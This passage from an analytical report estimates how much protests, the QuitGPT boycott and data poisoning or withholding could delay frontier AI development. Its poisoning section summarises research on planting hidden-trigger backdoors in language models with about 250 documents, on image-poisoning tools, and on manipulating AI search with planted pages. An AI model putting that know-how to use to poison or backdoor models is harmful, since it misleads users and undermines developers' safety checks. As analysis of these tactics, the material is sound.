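A later, much stricter re-analysis discarded every study that merely compared places with and without protests, and dropped the Black Lives Matter study because it had failed checks. That left three peaceful protests, with a pooled effect of about 1.6 percentage points. To see how much unpublished failures might matter, the author added one imaginary study showing no effect for each real study. This halved the pooled effect to 0.8 points, only just distinguishable from zero. The author, who disclosed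 a past donation to PauseAI's American branch, still put the chance that protest works in some contexts at 90 per cent.

I find no fault with that figure as a claim about large peaceful protests, but it is hard to carry over to AI.

The studies all cover nationwide American events with large crowds and causes already close to the political mainstream. Özden and Glover mostly looked at movements with at least 1,000 active participants, and Özden has acknowledged that almost nobody studies small protests. Voters may also see a call to halt a whole field of research as more radical than a call for lower taxes or cleaner air.

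Changing votes and opinions is also very different from slowing an industry, and none of these researchers measured an industry's pace. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) came closest, because they looked for physical effects of Earth Day. Counties where it rained on 22 April 1970 had more birth defects about ten years later, while rain on other days around that date showed no such link. Their explanation is that better-attended events built support for environmental protection, which reduced pollution. If they are right, a single day of demonstrations can have large effects through politics. But those effects took a decade to appear, and at the rates of progress described earlier, AI developers would multiply their effective compute many times over in that time.

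### Extreme tactics and violence

If small crowds lead a movement to use more extreme tactics, it may lose support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protesters who used either moderate methods or extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Participants supported movements less when the protesters used extreme methods, and in five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of the cause itself. They saw the extreme actions as immoral and identified less with the people who took them.

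An extreme group can nevertheless help the moderate groups in its movement. A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its extreme wing. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested for this effect in two experiments with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not increase support for the moderates.

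Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Social Change Lab surveyed the British public before and after disruptive climate protests. Only 18 per cent supported the protests, but support for climate policies did not fall. A critic pointed out that people may tell a surveyor what sounds respectable, which could hide a backlash.

The contrast can help moderates only if the public can tell the groups apart, and violence in 2026 made that harder. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", as Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026) reports. Four days later, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then threatened people at the company's headquarters. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov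 cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports charges of attempted murder and arson. In July a judge was still setting the date of his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The Week's *AI* describes two further arrests over alleged gunfire outside Altman's house that weekend.

The firebombing suspect had posted on PauseAI's online forum two years earlier. A co-founder of Stop AI said the suspect had also asked on that group's server whether he could discuss violence, and never returned after moderators told him it would get him banned. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI policy, blamed the "rhetoric of the pause/stop crowd". PauseAI condemned the attack. Mauro Lubrano, who studies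 anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune (2026) that it is easy to conflate groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

There is no evidence that the attacks delayed a model, but they did make things harder for people who protest peacefully. Abrams (2026) writes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a potential national security threat. By September, Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, were reporting threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Given this, Wasow's result and the experiments, violence is a poor choice even for someone who cares only about delay.

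Peaceful protesters face a milder criticism, that a crowd of two dozen discredits the cause by showing how few people care. Organisers reply that every movement starts small. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the February march "will be tiny compared to what comes next". The Greek news site Enikos reported that Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student at the November rally, compared the movement to a whisper, saying that there is silence if people stop whispering but a lot of noise if many whisper together.

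London's growth from a few dozen people to 300 in eight months supports Miller, but San Francisco's turnout of over 200 in July, dozens in September and 150 in November does not. Small crowds are a poor guide to public opinion, since 52 per cent of Americans worry about AI, according to the figure Krištopaitytė cites. No study shows that small peaceful protests either reduce or increase support for a cause.

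### How much delay protest can cause

A rally causes almost no direct delay, because by itself it removes none of the inputs to AI development. It could lead staff to quit, but by the conversion used earlier, persuading one frontier researcher in a hundred to resign for good would delay progress by about half a day. No report of the September march mentions anyone leaving because of it, and Coxon had resigned before the march. Employee letters and refusals may matter more than resignations, but marches are only one of many things that might prompt them.

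Protest also has little effect through voters at present. If each of the 50 walkout sites had drawn two dozen people, as OpenAI's office did, and each protester had moved 12.6 votes, as in the Tea Party study, the walkout would have moved about 15,000 votes, or 300 in each place. That estimate is probably too high, because Tea Party supporters had a party to vote for and the walkout's supporters did not. Three hundred votes could decide a council seat or a close local ballot measure, but rarely a congressional race.

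Protests could have their largest effect by persuading officials, but that effect is also the least certain. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher on the July march, thought that demonstrations alone may not be enough but could lead more people to contact their representatives. Even a successful national law would leave foreign competitors free to continue, so Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at the November rally, argued that only a treaty would be enough. The protesters' demand has therefore moved from a pledge by one chief executive to an agreement between two governments.

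If a year of protests raised the chance of a one-year international halt by 0.1 percentage points, the expected delay would be about nine hours. For an expected delay of days, protests would have to raise that chance by about one percentage point, which would require noticeable influence on two governments. One of them tolerates very little protest at home, and the evidence that protest changes policy is weak even in democracies. For protests of the present size, an expected delay of hours is therefore easier to defend than one of days.

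## Boycotts: what lost customers cost an AI company

Unlike a march, a boycott takes money directly from a company. The main example in AI is QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026 and urged people to cancel their subscriptions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. It grew fastest after 28 February, when OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. According to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), Anthropic had wanted legal guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours.

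### What QuitGPT asked for

QuitGPT's organisers wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and the company to refuse mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. They set out these demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. They did not ask OpenAI to slow down, and said, "We are not an anti-AI movement." Their original grievance was a donation to a pro-Trump fund by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, which the campaign put at $25 million. The complaint most closely related to the pace of development was that OpenAI was spending $50 million to oppose state regulation of AI. Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement* found that complaint on the campaign's website.

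The campaign also recommended alternatives to ChatGPT, including Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and some smaller, more private services, according to The News International's *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’?* (2026). OpenAI could therefore have met every demand, or lost every customer to Claude, without frontier development slowing down.

The boycotters and the people marching for a pause were at least partly different groups. London's largest AI march took place on the day OpenAI announced its deal, but the marchers whom Transformer asked about the Pentagon dispute hadn't been following it.

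### Pledges and measured behaviour

QuitGPT's published totals rose quickly. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported about 17,000 pledges before the Pentagon deal. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported that by 2 March the campaign was claiming 1.5 million people had "taken action". Within days it claimed 2.5 million, counting anyone who had cancelled, promised to stop using the app or just shared news of the boycott. The organisers later told Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined, but estimated that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, or one for every 22 participants. Nobody has independently verified either number.

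Independent data show that ChatGPT uninstalls rose sharply but involved a small share of users. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. American uninstalls rose 295 per cent in a day on 28 February, and averaged three times their usual level over the four days to 3 March. But ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were only 2 per cent below the previous week. Uninstalls can triple without much effect on the number of users if few people normally delete the app. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and many who deleted it had probably never paid.

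The reaction faded over the following two months. ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 per cent above the previous year's level in March and 132 per cent above it in April, according to Sensor Tower data in Futurism. Much of April's increase came from more people having the app. The website techyes reports that ChatGPT's monthly users had grown 78 per cent over roughly the same period, so uninstalls per user were up by only about 30 per cent. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the app reached that number in June.

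Payment records don't show a wave of cancellations either. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 per cent of those who had not also been paying for Claude were still subscribers. For comparison, Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention* found that 89 per cent of paying customers remained after three months and 74 per cent after nine, which suggests about 81 per cent after six. The two firms selected their customers differently, and YipitData may miss some cancellations. Neither method could detect the loss of 200,000 people, who were only 0.4 per cent of the 50 million subscribers OpenAI claimed in February.

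By December OpenAI had more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). That total includes business subscriptions, which OpenAI counted separately in February, when it had about 9 million. Even with those added to the February figure, subscriptions grew by about 70 per cent in the year of the boycott.

### What the cancellations are worth

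If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year in revenue. To judge the size of that loss, we have to compare it with OpenAI's annual revenue, which outsiders know only from press reports. These reports usually give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed source for the quarterly figure, which is equivalent to $40 billion a year. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The $70 billion figure now looks too high. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in September that the figure was about $50 billion, and Gupta, in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2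 launch*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

| Reported run rate | 200,000 cancellations ($48 million a year) | 1 million cancellations ($240 million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (from third-quarter revenue) | 0.12% | 0.60% |
| $50 billion (end of November) | 0.10% | 0.48% |
| $70 billion (Mills, September) | 0.07% | 0.34% |

The Pentagon contract is worth $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). About 830,000 subscribers would have to stop paying for a year to cost OpenAI that much, which is four times as many as the organisers claim to have persuaded.

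Free users matter even less financially. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by November they were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $2 billion a year, or less than $2 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses that income but no longer needs computing power to answer that person's questions.

The formula for one-off cuts converts this loss into a delay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and its operating loss of $10.9 billion, which together imply costs of about $84 billion a year. If OpenAI had to cut its spending by the $240 million it lost, and research computing shrank in proportion, the company would fall about nine hours behind. To delay it by a full day, about 2.6 million subscribers would have to leave for a year. Both figures assume that OpenAI finds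 no other money and that the departing customers don't pay another frontier AI developer instead.

### Where the customers went

When a customer moves from ChatGPT to Claude, the $20 goes to a different company but still helps pay for frontier development. Any delay therefore depends on how many people stopped paying for AI altogether. No published data track QuitGPT's participants after they left, so any estimate has to rely on data for the whole market.

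Apptopia's brief *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) covers the month after the deal. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 42 per cent in February to 38.7 per cent in March, while Claude's rose from about 4 per cent to 10. The market grew by 5 per cent, so ChatGPT's daily users fell by about 3 per cent and Claude gained more than four times as many as ChatGPT lost. Some people will have used both apps and others were new to chatbots, but there is no sign of a general retreat from AI.

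The receipts analysed by YipitData give a more direct estimate for people who were already paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. By the end of June, 27.5 per cent of this group had dropped ChatGPT, and 24.7 per cent had dropped ChatGPT but kept Claude. About nine in ten of those who left ChatGPT were therefore still paying a frontier developer. The share is probably lower among boycotters in general, since everyone in this group had a Claude subscription before the campaign began. But if nine in ten is roughly right, a million cancellations would take only $24 million a year out of frontier development. Removing the $620 million needed to delay OpenAI by one day would then require 26 million cancellations, about a quarter of ChatGPT's paying customers.

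The boycott does not explain all of this shift. Apptopia found that ChatGPT's American share had already fallen from 57 per cent in August 2025 to 42 per cent in February 2026, mostly to Gemini's benefit. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (2026) attributes Claude's growth to new products and viral marketing as well as the Pentagon dispute, and dates the steepest rise to late January and February. Epoch AI surveyed representative samples of American adults and found that weekly use of Claude rose from 3.0 per cent in early March to 4.4 per cent ten days later. Epoch AI didn't ask why, and only about 50 to 90 people in each round used Claude.

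Losing customers may even speed up a company's work, because a developer that loses them to a better product has a reason to release its next model sooner. OpenAI spent the rest of 2026 trying to regain ground from Anthropic, and The Straits Times credits its recovery to new models and aggressive price cuts. The boycott added at most a little to the pressure on OpenAI to release models sooner.

The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, quotes his examples, the 1977 campaign against Nestlé and the 2023 one against Bud Light, where people had plenty of good alternatives. Easy switching helps a boycott punish one company, but it undermines a boycott meant to slow AI, because the best alternatives to ChatGPT come from other frontier developers. Boycotting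 all of them would avoid this problem, but people would have to give up a useful tool instead of changing brands, and far fewer would probably join.

### Why OpenAI can absorb the loss

OpenAI doesn't depend on this year's customers to pay for this year's research. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). A loss of $240 million equals about two days of cash burn at the 2026 rate. OpenAI has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to the Wall Street Journal report, and is raising more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

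Investors supply this money because they expect revenue to grow, so a boycott could do more damage by making them doubt that growth. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and was losing subscribers. The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets* adds that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had worried that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts. She and Altman called the suggestion of a rift over computing power "ridiculous". Roytburg (2026) reports that shares in SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, fell about 10 per cent on the news. But the Journal attributed the missed targets to ground lost to Anthropic in coding and business sales, and ChatGPT's growth had begun to slow before QuitGPT existed.

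The boycott's organisers claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so there is no market price that could show such a fall. The figure is about 31 times the yearly revenue from 200,000 subscriptions, which suggests that someone multiplied the lost revenue by a typical ratio of valuation to sales.

### Publicity, staff and large customers

Research on older boycotts suggests that publicity often matters more than lost sales. Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). He found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and his later work linked such coverage to falls in the target's share price. These findings are correlations, and newspapers may pay more attention to boycotts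 that are already likely to succeed.

OpenAI's response fits that pattern. According to SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*, Altman wrote on 2 March, two days after announcing the deal, that it had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to revise it. Hardly any lost revenue could have shown up in the company's accounts by then. The new terms prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Pentagon AI deal triggers 295% surge in ChatGPT uninstalls*. They also exclude military intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless the parties modify the contract. OpenAI had already ruled out directing autonomous weapons when it announced the deal, so that limit was not a concession. The organisers were still demanding an end to the political donations when Psst.org interviewed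 them.

Aiden McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, also objected publicly, writing that he didn't think the deal was worth it and describing intense internal discussion. Executives have good reason to care more about losing staff than subscribers. By the conversion used earlier, permanently losing 1% of researchers delays progress by about half a day, longer than the delay from losing a million subscribers for a year. If a boycott embarrassed a few dozen researchers into leaving, their departure could therefore slow progress more than the lost sales would, provided they didn't join another frontier developer.

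Large customers also give campaigners more leverage than individual subscribers do. Brockman has said that businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue. At the University of Edinburgh, one QuitGPT supporter collected 500 signatures asking it to cancel a contract that the organisers value at over a million dollars a year. That equals about 4,200 individual subscriptions, so each signature could count for about eight cancellations if the university agreed. But cancelling would reduce the money going to frontier development only if the university didn't sign a similar contract with Anthropic or Google.

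## Poisoned and withheld data: what it does to a frontier model

The public supplies much of the text, code and imagery that AI companies train on, usually without agreeing to it. People who object to AI can therefore try to spoil or withdraw that material, even if they have never been customers. Either tactic slows frontier development only if it makes the next model less capable or more expensive to build.

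### What happens to hostile material on its way to a model

Crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, collect most of the raw text. A planted page gets into that text only if a crawler copies it. Developers also keep old copies of the web, and planting a false page today cannot change them. Common Crawl, a public archive behind many training sets, holds pages from as far back as 2008.

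Developers then throw away much of what they have collected, using filters to remove spam, nonsense and pages that don't resemble useful writing. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter and review data long before they become part of a model. Crude gibberish is easy to catch, but plausible falsehoods are harder because most filters measure the quality of the writing and don't check facts. Developers also remove duplicates, so a thousand copies of one hostile page may count as one.

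In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the text that remains. Each document changes the model's internal numbers very slightly. One odd page among billions has almost no effect, but a consistent pattern that nothing else in the data contradicts can have a lasting effect.

Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Developers use examples they have written, bought or generated, and reward the model for doing tasks well. Website owners have no direct access to this stage, although a hostile contractor might. More training on clean data can also weaken behaviour the model learned earlier.

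A chatbot can also search the web while it answers a question, so a false page can affect the answer within hours even though the model itself hasn't changed. Many reports of successful poisoning describe this kind of interference, which doesn't affect how capable the next model will be.

### Protecting a style and spoiling a concept

Glaze protects an artist's style by altering images in ways that people barely notice, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong style. Its developers released it as a free application in March 2023. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that anyone can still imitate artists from work they posted before the tool existed, and that nobody can guarantee the protection will survive future techniques.

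Nightshade is more aggressive. It alters images so that a model trained on them misunderstands a concept and might, for example, draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. *Nightshade* (2023) describes the tool as a deterrent against companies that ignore artists' wishes, and suggests that Disney might apply it to pictures of Cinderella. The paper argues that the tool works even if a company learns to detect the altered images, because the company will then leave them out of its training data. That gives the artist what they wanted without necessarily delaying the company's models.

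Researchers have developed countermeasures to both Glaze and Nightshade. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that Glaze 2.0 gave no better protection than its predecessor against imitators who first process the images, although the researchers tested the new version on only one artist's work. LightShed, a removal tool, works on both. It estimates the hidden alteration, subtracts it from the image and gives a confidence score for whether the image had been altered, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). Glaze's developers have released updates in response to some attacks. *GLEAN* (2024), which presents another removal tool, mentions a version 2.1 that they claimed was more resistant.

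This contest matters a great deal to illustrators but has very little effect on the pace of frontier development, because Glaze and Nightshade target image generators. The skills that worry people who want a pause, such as programming and research, come mainly from training on text and code.

### The 250-document study

The best evidence that a small amount of poisoned data can have a large effect on a model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

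Researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to plant a backdoor. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

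Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German. They found it again when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same test on a frontier model. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* therefore overstates the result when it says 250 documents can open a backdoor in a model "of any size". The researchers also didn't check whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. When they continued pre-training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

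### Why general capability is harder to damage

Someone who wants to slow AI would need to make a model worse at ordinary work, which is almost the opposite of what the experiment tested. Souly and colleagues imitated an attacker who wants to stay hidden, so a successful backdoor had to leave the model working normally without the trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. A company with such a model has a security problem, but it can still use the model to write code or help build its successor.

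ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* distinguishes targeted attacks, which make a model produce chosen outputs, from nontargeted ones, which lower its overall performance. The 250-document result concerns targeted attacks. A few hundred documents are enough to give a strange trigger phrase a meaning because it has none in the clean data. Making a model bad at arithmetic is harder because the poisoned documents have to outweigh an enormous number of correct sums.

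Delaying a frontier model by one day would take roughly 150 billion tokens of poisoned text, about 350,000 times as much as the 250 documents contained. This rough estimate assumes that the model learns from 20 trillion tokens and that the poison does nothing except waste the computing power spent on it. It also assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, in which case, by the formula for one-off cuts, a one-day delay requires a loss of about 0.74 per cent.

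Poisoned data that teaches a model mistakes could do more harm than text that merely wastes computing power. But developers test their models repeatedly during training, and if scores fall, they can go back to an earlier saved version and look for the cause. These tests miss a hidden trigger because it leaves general performance intact, but they are much more likely to detect damage serious enough to slow research.

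Poisoned data can make a model harm users without reducing its capability. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001 per cent of a data set's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical errors, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. A developer relying on those tests would have released the model on schedule.

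### Poison Fountain and similar campaigns

Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, asks website owners to send AI crawlers to a supply of code containing deliberate errors. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and says it intends to harm such systems. Futurism reports that one organiser told The Register the project's members work for major American AI companies. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research showing that poisoning can work with small amounts of malicious data, though that research mostly concerns narrow attacks.

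Supporters aim to feed crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At about four bytes a token, a terabyte of text is about 250 billion tokens, more than a day's delay would take by the rough calculation above. But that calculation counts only poison that ends up in training. A company that recognises the source can discard the text or stop crawling those sites. Futurism noted in January that nobody knew how many sites would take part or how easily companies could filter the material out. No measurement published since then shows that the poison has made any frontier model worse.

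Traps for web crawlers lead them through an endless maze of generated pages, some filled with nonsense. Many site owners set them up simply because crawlers run up their bandwidth bills. One administrator found a maze useful mainly for identifying misbehaving crawlers so that he could slow them down. Some musicians upload deliberately mislabelled tracks to confuse music generators, but even complete success would not affect the models that write software.

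False answers in AI search have attracted more publicity. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Its members got DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, though DuckDuckGo seems to have since corrected the error. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater in tech journalism. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. No company could have trained and released a new model on the page that quickly, so the chatbots must have found it by searching, although Schneier's title refers to training data.

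A preprint covered in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* found that 13 words of planted text could make AI agents give out spam fairly consistently. Governments can do the same on a larger scale. ExecutiveGov describes Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites that popular chatbots have cited. Both tactics mislead the chatbots' users.

A company can respond by dropping a source. In August 2026 the tracking firm Promptwatch reported that ChatGPT seemed to have become much less likely to use Reddit in its searches. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such changes, could not confirm whether OpenAI had told the model to avoid it. Whatever the reason, the change shows how quickly a chatbot can stop relying on even a very popular site.

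### The theory that cost and distrust will do the work

Some supporters don't expect poisoning to ruin a model. Bailey, in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, hopes that if enough people do it, AI output will become less accurate and less desirable, and companies will have to ask permission before using anyone's work. He admits that his own contribution is tiny and may not work. One commenter in the online discussion *Poison Fountain* argued that every period in which AI is worse gives people that much more time for real action.

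Extra filtering would cause some delay. If it used 1 per cent of a developer's effective compute, the developer would fall behind by about 1.4 days. Companies already filter heavily because the web is full of spam and machine-written text, so only the filtering they add because of poisoning counts towards this delay.

Lost trust could slow AI development more than a boycott of one company, because people who stop trusting AI answers in general won't move to a competitor. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI would fall a day behind if about 2.6 million subscribers left for a year. But poisoning would have to cause those departures, and users can rarely tell a poisoned answer from an ordinary mistake. OpenAI kept gaining subscribers while these campaigns were running.

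Opinions also differ on whether poisoning is legitimate resistance. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) compares it to sabotage by workers and to civil disobedience such as the Montgomery bus boycott. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate models but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. The Montgomery comparison fits withholding better than poisoning, because Black residents withheld their fares from the bus company for 13 months. The boycott ended when courts ruled segregated buses unconstitutional.

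### Blocked crawlers and data strikes

Website owners can try to withhold data by listing the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore this request, and Bailey thinks AI companies have deliberately broken the social contract behind it.

Blocking is most common on the sites that matter most to developers. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) gathers the main counts. One audit of three training sets found restrictive rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample. A 2025 count found that 10.6 per cent of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60 per cent of reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, but only 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites did. A company that obeyed every request would therefore collect a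 less reliable selection of news. These figures overstate how many people have protested, because hosting platforms sometimes supply the robots.txt file.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how respecting websites' opt-outs from AI crawling affects a model's performance. They took a large set of educational web pages and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which eliminated 8 per cent of the text. Then they trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full set and another on the reduced set. Averaged over ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on the full set scored 42.5 per cent and the other scored 42.8. A third model, trained after they also removed 1,158 news publishers (about another 4 per cent of the text), scored 42.6.

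So little changed partly because other sites had republished the text. Removing the sites that blocked crawlers, including the New York Times site, reduced the share of documents with long passages matching the newspaper's articles only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. About three-quarters of the matches remained, many of them in copies on other sites, which a publisher can't withdraw.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about frontier models. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so it shows the effect of losing certain kinds of text, but not of running short of text altogether. Some of the tests were also too hard for models of this size to reveal much. On one with five possible answers per question, every model scored about 20 per cent, the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues did find losses in medical knowledge, in facts drawn from tables and lists, and in resistance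 to false claims, so specialist publishers have more bargaining power than newspapers.

In a data strike, users can delete data they have already supplied as well as block crawlers. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes how such strikes could work. Heavy users have a disproportionate effect, and a strike can target one part of a service. A model keeps what it has learned after the original data are deleted, so deletion works only if the law forces companies to retrain their models. The simulations behind this work include strikes against film recommendations. These results may have little bearing on frontier models, because a film service needs to know what its own users like, while a language model can learn the same fact from any of thousands of people. The removal of 1,158 news publishers is a closer test for frontier models.

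Lawsuits can also make data more expensive. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reproduces its articles word for word and attributes invented articles to the newspaper. If a court made OpenAI pay $1 billion and the company cut its research in proportion, the delay would be about 1.6 days, using the earlier conversion. A ban on training with unlicensed text would be much more serious, but it would bind only developers within the court's jurisdiction.

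### What developers can use instead

Developers can pay for data. 404 Media reported that Google's deal for Reddit's content was worth $60 million. Ten such licences a year would cost about 0.7 per cent of OpenAI's yearly spending, equivalent to roughly a day's progress. Payment may satisfy publishers who wanted a share of the profits, but it removes the pressure that people hoping for a slowdown were relying on.

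Developers can also generate training text with existing models. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies are running out of natural data and will train more and more on synthetic material. Synthetic text can rephrase old sources or supply worked examples, and developers can make it from archives older than any poisoning campaign. It cannot supply events or medical findings that are missing from its sources, and a model trained on it may repeat the mistakes of the model that generated it.

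Training on tasks with checkable answers depends least on data from the public. The model writes a program, an automatic test runs it, and training reinforces the programs that pass. This also works for mathematics problems with known solutions or proofs that software can verify. The reward comes from the checker, so a false web page cannot directly corrupt it. The method still starts from a model that learned language from ordinary text, and it suits programming better than history or medical advice. But programming and mathematics are the skills most useful for AI research.

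### How much delay, and who bears the cost

If good text is the bottleneck, losing some of it has a larger effect than the percentage suggests. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text. Under the rule of thumb that Souly and colleagues followed, about 20 tokens per parameter, the two should grow together. The largest well-balanced training run therefore depends on the square of the available text. If a share *s* goes missing, the delay in years is

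*d* = 2 × ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln *G*

With *G* at 15, as before, and *s* at 8 per cent, the result is about 22 days. If every news publisher in the experiment also left and nobody replaced the text, it would rise to about 33 days.

| Disruption | Assumption | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger that leaves general capability intact | Nobody finds it before release | None |
| Poison makes up 0.1% of training tokens | It only wastes computing power | 3 hours |
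| Extra filtering | It uses 1% of effective compute | 1.4 days |
| All sites that block crawlers disappear (8% of text) | Developers replace nine-tenths of it | 2 days |
| All sites that block crawlers disappear (8% of text) | Text is the bottleneck and developers replace none | 22 days |

The 22-day figure is close to a worst case for today's level of blocking because it assumes that companies obey every robots.txt file and discard the copies they already hold. Since companies can also use licensed and synthetic data, withholding would likely delay development by between zero and a few days. Poisoning would probably delay it by hours, because no campaign has shown a measurable effect on a frontier model. A steady decline in the supply of good data would matter more because it could reduce the rate of progress, but the web closures so far don't show that this is happening.

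Poisoned data may reach every developer that crawls the open web, so unlike a boycott, it doesn't automatically help the leader's competitors. A company that discovered a dangerous backdoor just before release might lose weeks. To cause an expected delay of one day a year, poisoning would need about a 7 per cent chance each year of delaying all the leading developers by two weeks at once, and no published evidence supports a probability that high.

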